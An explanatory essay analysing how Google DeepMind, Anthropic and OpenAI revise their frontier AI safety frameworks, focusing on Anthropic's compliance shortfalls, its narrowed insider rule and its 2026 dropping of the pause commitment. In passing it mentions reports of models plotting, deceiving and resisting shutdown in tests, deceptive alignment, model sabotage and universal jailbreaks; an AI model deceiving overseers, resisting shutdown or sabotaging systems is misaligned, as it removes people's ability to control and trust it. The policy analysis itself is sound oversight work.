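# How AI developers could learn systematically from revising their own safety frameworks

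## What AI safety frameworks are and how they are revised

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Severe risks are those that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or working against the people who are supposed to control it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first company policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published a policy by the time Anthropic's was at version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. These policies began as voluntary commitments, and some laws now impose additional duties.

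Companies revise their frameworks often because much of a framework deals with capabilities that no model has when the company writes it. When Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its first version, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models" and expected the document to change significantly as the company learned from using it. A framework therefore combines rules with guesses about which dangers will come first, how well tests will detect them and which safeguards will hold. When a company revises its framework, it can check those guesses against what has happened.

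### The parts of a framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, starts from threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. The company traces the main foreseeable paths to such harm in four areas. Three concern misuse by people: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which means using a very persuasive model to change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high. The fourth covers the risk that models will speed up AI research beyond what society can manage, as well as misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

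For each path, Google DeepMind identifies the minimum a model would have to be able to do, and calls this capability threshold a Critical Capability Level. Some of these thresholds are fairly concrete. For example, a model reaches the highest research threshold when it can do all the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The cyber threshold is much looser. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm "at severe scale", and how much help is enough remains a matter of judgement. Events can more easily show that a concrete threshold was in the wrong place and needs revising, because almost any outcome is compatible with a loose one. The company has also set two Tracked Capability Levels below the critical levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

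Google DeepMind uses tests called evaluations to judge how close a model is to a threshold. It runs them before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and again if a later version has gained so much capability that the earlier case for release may no longer hold. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to approximate the systems that others will build with it. The company also sets alert thresholds a little below the critical levels, so that it has some notice before a model reaches them. For the research thresholds, it can also assess how much AI has accelerated work in its own laboratory.

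Frameworks also set out safeguards. Security measures protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft and tampering. Google DeepMind uses a scale from the research organisation RAND to recommend a security level for each critical threshold: "2+" for the three misuse thresholds, and 3 and 4 for the two research thresholds. Deployment measures limit what people can do with the model, or what the model can do by itself. They include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and verifying users' identities.

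Suppose a new Gemini model crosses the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Experts first judge how far the model is from the critical level. If it is still distant and the risk is acceptable, the company may reset the alert threshold. If the model has reached the critical level, staff develop safeguards, test them by trying to break them, and write a safety case, an assessable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body reviews the case before any general release, and incidents after release can reopen it. The company may also judge a release acceptable partly because another firm's public model is as capable and less well protected.

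Google DeepMind's framework is vague about who makes decisions. It refers to "the appropriate governance function" and describes legal, compliance and safety reviews in a single paragraph, without naming a committee or an officer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis on Substack, judged the update an improvement overall but found the governance section thin, with limited external accountability. Anthropic and OpenAI are more specific. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee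 oversees the decisions.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

A company usually publishes a new version of its safety framework with a change note explaining what it changed and why. Google DeepMind's notes are clear about what changed but give less detail about the reasons.

Version 1.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, released in May 2024, covered four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted seven critical levels in it. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the company aimed to have the framework fully implemented by early 2025, a target that outsiders could later check.

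The second version, published in February 2025, added a recommended security level for each critical threshold. It also introduced the safety case for misuse risks and a first approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that a system deliberately undermines human control. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) attributes these changes to work with outside experts and to applying the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. This partly addresses the 2024 target, but the company did not say whether implementation was complete. It also did not report any flaws in version 1.0 that the Gemini 2.0 evaluations had revealed. It cited "wider research" as the basis for the security levels and justified the safety case by its belief that all critical capabilities warrant such a thorough process.

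In version 3.0, released in September 2025, the company added the threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety cases to large-scale use of advanced research models inside Google. It also addressed the possibility that a misaligned model might interfere with attempts to direct it or shut it down. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the update incorporated "lessons learned from implementing previous versions", but did not name any. They linked the manipulation threshold to the company's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. Evidence relevant to the shutdown risk was also available. Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that recent models had plotted and deceived in test scenarios, but the change note mentions no such tests.

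Five months before the manipulation threshold was introduced, OpenAI made the opposite change. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it moved persuasion out of its framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Both companies may have been right about their own products, but neither announcement contains a finding that would let an outsider judge.

Version 3.1, of April 2026, introduced the tracked levels, which Flynn and colleagues' updated note describes as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. The company also merged misalignment with machine-learning research and raised the recommended security for the misuse thresholds to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. Again it cited no incident or test result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, shows that the company uses the new levels, with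 separate assessments against tracked and critical levels for CBRN and for loss of control. Showing that the tracked levels catch risks sooner would require a case in which one flagged something that the critical levels alone would have missed.

A company may learn more from a revision than a thin change note shows. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework or the company's adherence to it has become inadequate. The review draws on the record of adherence, research and evaluation results, and corporate governance bodies then examine the review. Google may therefore have a fuller account internally, but the company does not commit to publishing it.

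### Version dates

| Company and framework | First version | Later versions | Current in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0: 17 May 2024 | 2.0: 4 February 2025<br>3.0: 22 September 2025<br>3.1: 17 April 2026 | 3.1 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0: 19 September 2023 | 2.0: 15 October 2024<br>2.1: 31 March 2025<br>2.2: 14 May 2025<br>3.0: 24 February 2026<br>3.1: 2 April 2026<br>3.2: 29 April 2026<br>3.3: 26 May 2026<br>3.4: 8 July 2026 | 3.4 |
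| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta: 18 December 2023 | 2: 15 April 2025 | 2 |

Google DeepMind lists no version after 3.1, and Anthropic still gave 3.4 as its current version on 2 December 2026. The date of OpenAI's first version comes from *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. In August 2026, after one of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework again. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

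The number of versions of a safety framework is a poor measure of how much its developer has learned. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, but described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications.

### Two kinds of learning and three questions

In the 1970s the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön drew a distinction that helps to sort these changes. In single-loop learning, an organisation notices that it is failing to meet a goal and corrects its actions but keeps the goal. In double-loop learning, it questions the goal itself or the assumptions behind it. Argyris often used the example of a thermostat, which does single-loop learning when it switches the heating on in a cold room. It would be doing double-loop learning if it could also assess whether 20 degrees was the right setting.

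Anthropic's revisions to its policy include an example of each. Under the first version, the company had to repeat its full set of tests after three months of improvements to an already trained model, even if it had not scaled up training. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explains in its changelog that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. This was single-loop learning, because the aim of noticing dangerous capabilities in time did not change. The February 2026 rewrite changed a premise of the policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The company no longer assumes that one developer can sensibly promise this alone, on the ground that the overall risk depends on all developers.

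The second change has the form of double-loop learning, but the form alone is weak evidence that the company learned from experience. A company may question a goal because experience has shown it to be mistaken or because keeping it has become expensive, and the change note can look much the same in either case.

Other professions have worked out routines for comparing plans with events:

- An after-action review is a structured discussion in which people compare what they meant to happen with what did happen, ask why, and decide what to do next.
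- In developmental evaluation, an evaluator works alongside a programme while its designers are still shaping it, and feeds findings into the changes.
- A blameless review of an incident looks for causes in systems and circumstances, and the organisation does not punish people for honest accounts.

An outsider can make a similar comparison for any new version of a safety framework by asking three questions.

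1. What did the company expect of the old version?
2. What happened?
3. Which change followed from the difference, and did anyone check later whether it worked?

Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that under version 1.0 the company would re-test its models with every sixfold increase in training compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Google DeepMind expected tests at those intervals, with a safety margin built in, to give warning before a model reached a critical level. The company has not said in its change notes whether they did. By version 3.1, it had replaced the fixed intervals with tests before a first release and after a material gain in capability. Neither the two later announcements nor the list of changes in version 3.1 mentions the switch. The old schedule may have missed something, cost too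 much, or stopped fitting the way Google trains models. Anthropic loosened a similar interval and published its reason, which makes that change far easier to assess.

A goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap, a list of public targets that accompanies its policy, comes closer to answering all three. The company runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. In February 2026, it set a goal of having an internal method by 1 January 2027 that would get past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the bounty's participants together. Before it knew the result, it recorded this deadline, how it would measure success and that it had "moderate confidence" of getting there. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters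 that ran between April and September. However, the company graded its own work, and the goal concerned a piece of research rather than a rule in the framework.

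## Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance

When Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it also published a list of requirements it had not fully met, under the heading "Learning from Experience". In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company said the list came from its first review of how well it had kept to the policy.

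Anthropic did not have to publish this review. Under its original policy (Anthropic, 2023), the Responsible Scaling Officer reported deficiencies to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter. The company had to produce a detailed post-mortem only after a serious failure, such as finding that a model had already reached the next level of risk during training. The four shortfalls it listed were much smaller. They are still unusually good evidence about a revision, because Anthropic named the rule, the event and the change that followed, whereas Google DeepMind has mentioned lessons without saying what they were.

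### The four shortfalls

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety framework required it to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that converts better training methods into an equivalent amount of extra computing power. Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said its teams had used the delay to improve their elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do.

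When Anthropic moved to the six-month interval in version 2.0, it also changed what the interval measures. Six months of accumulated improvements now triggered a full assessment, which staff should "ideally" finish within about a month, so two finished assessments could be about seven months apart without a breach. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical forum post, also pointed out that the company promised to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due but did not define the word. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already meant at least every six months. That was probably the intention, but the new wording was still ambiguous, although Anthropic had rewritten the clause partly to remove a different ambiguity.

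Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy contained five sample tasks for judging whether a model could act autonomously, such as writing a simple worm or planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source model. Each would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic later used different tasks without amending the policy. It concluded that the new tasks tested autonomy better and that the policy's wording was ambiguous about whether the switch required an amendment.

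The forum post at first rejected that explanation and accused Anthropic of treating the threshold as only an early warning. Its author withdrew the charge after another commenter went through the wording. The main text of version 1.0 defined the threshold by the tasks in an appendix, but the appendix described them as placeholders that would almost certainly change. The commenter still thought the tasks were a poor early warning, because they were meant to be about as hard as the threshold.

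In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped fixed tests and instead required its staff to argue, with evidence, that a model is far enough below each threshold. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides what to do, and the company aims to clarify the wording in the next update. Anthropic also turned the old autonomy threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it leads to more testing but no longer automatically requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the company's name for a set of stronger safeguards.

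**Missing elicitation techniques.** Under version 1.0, staff had to test models with the best elicitation techniques they knew. Some evaluations lacked two basic ones, best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step). Without them, a test can underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and began to track such gaps systematically.

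Anthropic said in its announcement that the techniques might have produced "slightly better" performance. The forum post contrasted the company's reassurances with its earlier report on Claude 3 Opus, in which Anthropic expected that it had "substantially under-elicited" the model. An employee who had worked on the policy update then said, more carefully, that the underestimate had been significant but the model was far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take it across. The critic agreed with this narrower claim.

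Anthropic had aimed to design its tests to trigger while a model was still sixfold below the dangerous level in effective compute. It tested after every fourfold increase, so a model that fell just short of the trigger in one round would still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 at the next. The tests in one domain, which Anthropic did not name, were not explicitly designed to establish this sixfold buffer.

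The company concluded that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, and that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale. In version 2.0 it replaced the numerical buffer with informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. It kept the fourfold testing interval, though the larger buffer had made that interval safe. This shortfall was arguably the most serious of the four, because it cast doubt on how much warning a passed test provided. It is also the only one Anthropic left out of its announcement, though the announcement linked to the full list.

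### Flexibility and tracking

Anthropic concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. The elicitation gap was the only shortfall it addressed mainly by changing its conduct. For the late evaluations, the changed tasks and the missing buffer, it relaxed or removed the rule it had not followed.

There is a good case for some of this. Anthropic had compared the first policy to building an aeroplane while flying it, and had put numbers into the policy before it knew whether anyone could measure them. If no available method can establish a sixfold buffer, keeping the figure gives readers false assurance, and an honest rough forecast is better. Anthropic also argues in the changelog to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests change too often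 for the board to approve each one. Version 2.0 was also stricter in one respect, because it required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if staff could not show that the model was far enough below it.

The case is weakest for the testing interval. A three-day delay could justify a short grace period or an earlier start, but not another three months. The longer interval depends on Anthropic's separate argument about thoroughness. That argument is plausible, but the changelog contains no comparison of evaluations done at different speeds, and the company did not say what result would show that six months was too long.

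Flexibility also gives the company's leaders more discretion. Under version 2.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence about a model was good enough, then shared their decision with the board and the Trust. A member of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, called the new policy weaker and vaguer. The forum poster agreed that it was vaguer, but noted that version 1.0 had contained few precise thresholds either. The same critic later accepted general security commitments because nobody yet knew which specific measures would be worth the effort, but added that a strong version would require outside audits.

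The lesson about tracking is harder to assess. In version 2.0, Anthropic committed to investigating possible breaches, documenting any corrective action and regularly reviewing its own compliance. It also committed to an internal reporting channel and a roughly annual outside review, appointed its co-founder Jared Kaplan as the new Responsible Scaling Officer, and advertised for someone to coordinate the teams involved. However, version 1.0 had already required quarterly reports of deficiencies. Anthropic's account of the review does not mention these reports, so an outsider cannot tell whether they missed the four shortfalls or recorded them but led to no action. Better tracking would fix the problem only if the reports had missed the shortfalls.

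Anthropic also promised to publish, from time to time, information about possible non-compliance. Its change notes for the next two versions contain no list like the one from 2024. The promise set no date and was not tied to new versions, so the lack of a new list does not mean Anthropic had stopped checking.

### The commitment dropped in version 2.1

In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model reaches the lower threshold when it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one when it can dramatically speed up AI progress.

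At the same time, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It said that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into levels, and that it would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic explained the removal in the changelog at the back of the policy, but its web summary mentions only the new commitment. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the change in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), after the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. He later updated the article to clarify that a PDF linked from Anthropic's page did discuss the removal.

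Anthropic had done much of what it promised. It had defined higher thresholds in version 2.1 and determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, although it had not yet described what those safeguards would involve. But the original commitment required the tests to exist before training began, which gave outsiders a deadline they could use, while the new commitment takes effect only when the company strengthens its safeguards.

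### The insider rule in version 2.2

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of people that ASL-3 security must protect a model's weights from. Eight days later, it released Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

The security standard requires strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. In what Anthropic called a minor revision, version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders, as well as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. It still covers other employees.

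The company gave a separate reason for each kind of model that needs ASL-3 security. For a model that could help amateurs make weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using the model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's protections, than through theft. The relatively few employees who could steal the weights would therefore add little risk. For a model that could replace junior researchers, it was worried about sabotage by the model inside the company, which generally does not require theft.

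Critics disputed both arguments. If someone stole a model for commercial reasons, its weights might then spread widely and give many people the unguarded access Anthropic feared. A model that could automate research would also be valuable to a rival with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's report on the new safeguards, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), partly supports the first objection. It explains that stolen weights would let attackers avoid the company's monitoring and give them the persistent access central to its weapons threat model.

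The size of the excluded group also matters. Many technical employees at an AI company may be able to request access to systems that process weights, and Anthropic did not give a number. The insider problem overlaps with the threat from attackers who remain in scope, because a criminal group can break in by taking over an employee's account.

The activation report repeats the narrower scope without adding to the argument for it, but it describes a control that also applies to the excluded insiders. Any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic therefore still took some precautions against these insiders, although the standard no longer required it to be well protected against them.

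Together, the two 2025 revisions also lowered the security expected for a model able to automate entry-level research, though neither change note describes this combined effect. Under version 2.0, Anthropic expected such a model to need security beyond ASL-3, strong enough to resist theft by states. Version 2.1 required only ASL-3 security for it, and version 2.2 then made ASL-3 less demanding.

After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4, Anthropic had decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model, so it almost certainly knew in mid-May that it was about to apply the standard it was narrowing. The company described the activation as a precaution because it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. But it also said that it could not rule this out, and its policy made ASL-3 mandatory in that case.

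The dates do not show that Anthropic's security fell short of the older wording, or that the company was ever in breach. Anthropic may have met the old standard, or used the interim measures the policy allowed. Staff preparing for the launch may also have looked closely at the insider clause for the first time and decided it did not fit the threat. Outside auditors had already suggested important improvements to the design of the ASL-3 controls, though Anthropic did not say whether any of these related to insiders.

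In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had been late and then explained the new interval. In May 2025, it explained why the narrower insider rule was acceptable, but not why it had reconsidered the rule that month. An assessment of Anthropic's security against the old wording, made before 14 May, would answer much of that question.

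## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the dispute over whether it was learning

Anthropic's early revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy changed particular rules. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company reconsidered what the policy was for. It published a list of four effects it had hoped for in 2023 and judged how far each had come about. It also dropped the policy's best-known promise, to hold back any model it could not make safe enough. Observers disagree about whether Anthropic did this because it had learned that the promise was a mistake or because keeping it was about to hurt the company.

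### The four hopes of 2023

Anthropic hoped the policy would make its own staff build safeguards faster, because a model could not launch without them. The company says this worked. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it developed classifiers, which scan users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It considers the cost of meeting the standard reasonable.

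The company also hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies and that these would shape industry standards and laws. It counts this as a success too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have made rules requiring leading developers to publish them. How much Anthropic influenced these changes is harder to establish. The company says both rivals followed within a few months, but Google DeepMind took eight months, and METR was promoting the same idea at the time.

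Anthropic expected its capability thresholds to create agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. This mostly failed because models came close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, since a model can answer questions about viruses without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory.

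Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, whose results it called ambiguous. It did not name the trial. The most likely candidate is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which appeared the same month, but the link is unconfirmed. The study compared novices who could use AI models with novices who used the internet. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core steps of building a virus from its genetic material, against 5 of 76 in the internet group. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of the internet group. If this is the trial Anthropic meant, "ambiguous" is a fair description. The study used models from mid-2025, which also fits Anthropic's complaint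 that stronger models arrive before such studies finish.

Anthropic's remaining hope was that governments would see the danger by the time AI reached later thresholds and would help coordinate a response. It expected those thresholds to require safeguards that no company could build alone. Instead, it says, policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety made little progress at the US federal level. The company cites RAND's judgement that RAND's highest security level is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

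This assessment is more candid than any that either company had attached to an earlier revision. Its main weakness is that Anthropic wrote its "rough description" of the four hopes two and a half years later. If Anthropic had recorded the hopes in 2023 and specified what would count as failure, it would have had less room to fit them to events.

### Karnofsky's account of the old policy

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0. His explanation for the rewrite differs in emphasis from the company's. In the policy, Anthropic stresses that less careful developers may overtake one that stops to add safeguards. Karnofsky says he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. He saw the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws and had been pushing for it since February 2025.

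Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best when it set a difficult but achievable goal. One such goal was making the weapons filters hard to evade, which took cooperation between many teams. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests and made sure that partner companies used the same filters. A public goal that leadership supported got busy people to help. He is unsure, though, whether this goal deserved so much effort.

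ASL-3 security had more mixed results. Some staff thought the standard required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to model weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without some of its main new controls. Anthropic excluded such employees from the standard in May 2025, perhaps partly because staff doubted they could meet the old wording before the launch.

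Preparation for ASL-4 went worse. People understood it to require protection against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that protection so soon without pausing development or nearly pausing it, potentially for years. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon, and the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work was gone.

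Karnofsky also felt pressure on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to slow down or stop, which he expected to badly damage the business and do the public little good. This created a strong incentive to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls as a result, and he gives no example of a judgement that the pressure changed.

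The problem he describes could affect any framework under which a company decides whether to impose a severe penalty on itself. Anthropic responded by reducing the penalty. It could instead have let someone outside the company decide, which would have relieved the same pressure and kept the promise.

Karnofsky thought Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards was a better model. Writing it required staff to collect information from across the company, which gave them a much clearer view of their biggest weaknesses and of which parts of the safety argument mattered most. Later, when someone proposed changing how the filters worked, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thought this discouraged, but did not prohibit, changes that would increase risk.

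### What version 3.0 changed

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic originally wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind, a line PC Gamer quoted after the rewrite. Version 3.0 contains no general commitment of this kind.

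Anthropic's commitment to pause was already conditional before the 2026 rewrite, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have had to press the US government to act. Many readers nonetheless took the commitment to be binding, and Anthropic did little to correct them.

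Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the company recommends that developers whose models could help create novel biological weapons be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean level 4 on RAND's security scale. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. It is keeping its existing safeguards but no longer promises to meet the higher standard alone.

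The company also removed its lower threshold for AI research, which was set at entry-level work. Under the old policy, if a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of misaligned models to an acceptable level. A model meets the remaining threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic added a category for sabotage by models with access to sensitive systems, and dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why.

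The rewrite still includes some promises to delay. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model above the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such a case for their own models and it cannot match them.

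Anthropic replaced the general promise with two kinds of public document. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it has decided to continue. The report must also describe any gap between the company's safeguards and what it recommends for the industry. The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with target dates, which Anthropic grades publicly but does not treat as hard commitments.

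### The cases for learning and retreat

The best evidence for learning is the contrast between ASL-3 and ASL-4. Staff built new defences for ASL-3, which was within reach, but planning stalled for ASL-4, which nobody knew how to reach. Replacing goals like ASL-4 with achievable, dated ones is a sensible response. The comparison is imperfect because ASL-3 was also much less burdensome to comply with, and any company finds it easier to keep promises that demand little.

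Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but liked it more as they studied it. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the promise and then relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think it is better for the company to admit its limits and publish more about its decisions. They also value the Risk Reports' coverage of internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release.

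The argument that the rewrite was a retreat rests partly on timing. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the entry-level research threshold. It added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It then removed the threshold. However, Anthropic had already done some of the work that crossing it would have required, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

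Much of the diagnosis was also old. In 2023, METR had already suggested an exception for a careful developer whose competitors raced ahead. The developer could continue, but would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe. Karnofsky himself had thought that year that protecting model weights from states might prove impossible if powerful AI came quickly. Anthropic could therefore have made its promise more clearly conditional from the start. It learned later how burdensome the promise would be and how little help to expect.

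The new policy also leaves most of the judging to the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what a good argument is. Williams and Freund similarly criticize the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for relying largely on self-reporting. They think that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, and that a Risk Report admitting such a risk would cause less alarm than a pause. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

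In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risk, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which publicly accuses Anthropic of using safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The statement came out the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Six days later, it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

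Anthropic announced version 3.0 and defended it at length, so "quietly" describes it poorly. The word fits version 2.1 better, because the company mentioned a dropped commitment only in the changelog. The signatures also don't amount to a shared verdict on the framework. The signatories include Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. These two are unlikely to agree on how strict a safety framework should be.

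Anthropic's diagnosis is better supported than its remedy. The higher thresholds may well have distorted the company's planning and put pressure on its judgement. But it chose the remedy that was least burdensome to itself, and did so as its models approached the thresholds.

### What would tell them apart

Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing dated drafts of version 3.0. If drafts from early 2025 already replaced the pause commitment and gave the same reasons, they would support Karnofsky's account. The change would look more like retreat if Anthropic dropped the commitment only late in drafting, as models neared the thresholds.

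If the old penalty distorted Anthropic's judgement, the company should also be readier now to admit that it has crossed a threshold. On 10 November 2026, it disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had determined it met the research threshold. It based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model was still below the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

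This fits Karnofsky's explanation, but a company retreating from its commitments might also admit to crossing a threshold once the admission had few consequences. The rewrite also did not end disagreement over such judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

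Costly action that no rule requires would be stronger evidence. On 30 November, only eleven days after Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause counts against the view that Anthropic dropped its promise to avoid ever having to hold a model back.

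However, a pause in general release need not stop the company from training models or using them in its own research, where the danger from automated AI research would begin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wanted to slow it down. It would help if Anthropic said how long the release pause will last, what evidence would end it, and whether the company now has the kind of lead over competitors that would trigger its promise to delay.

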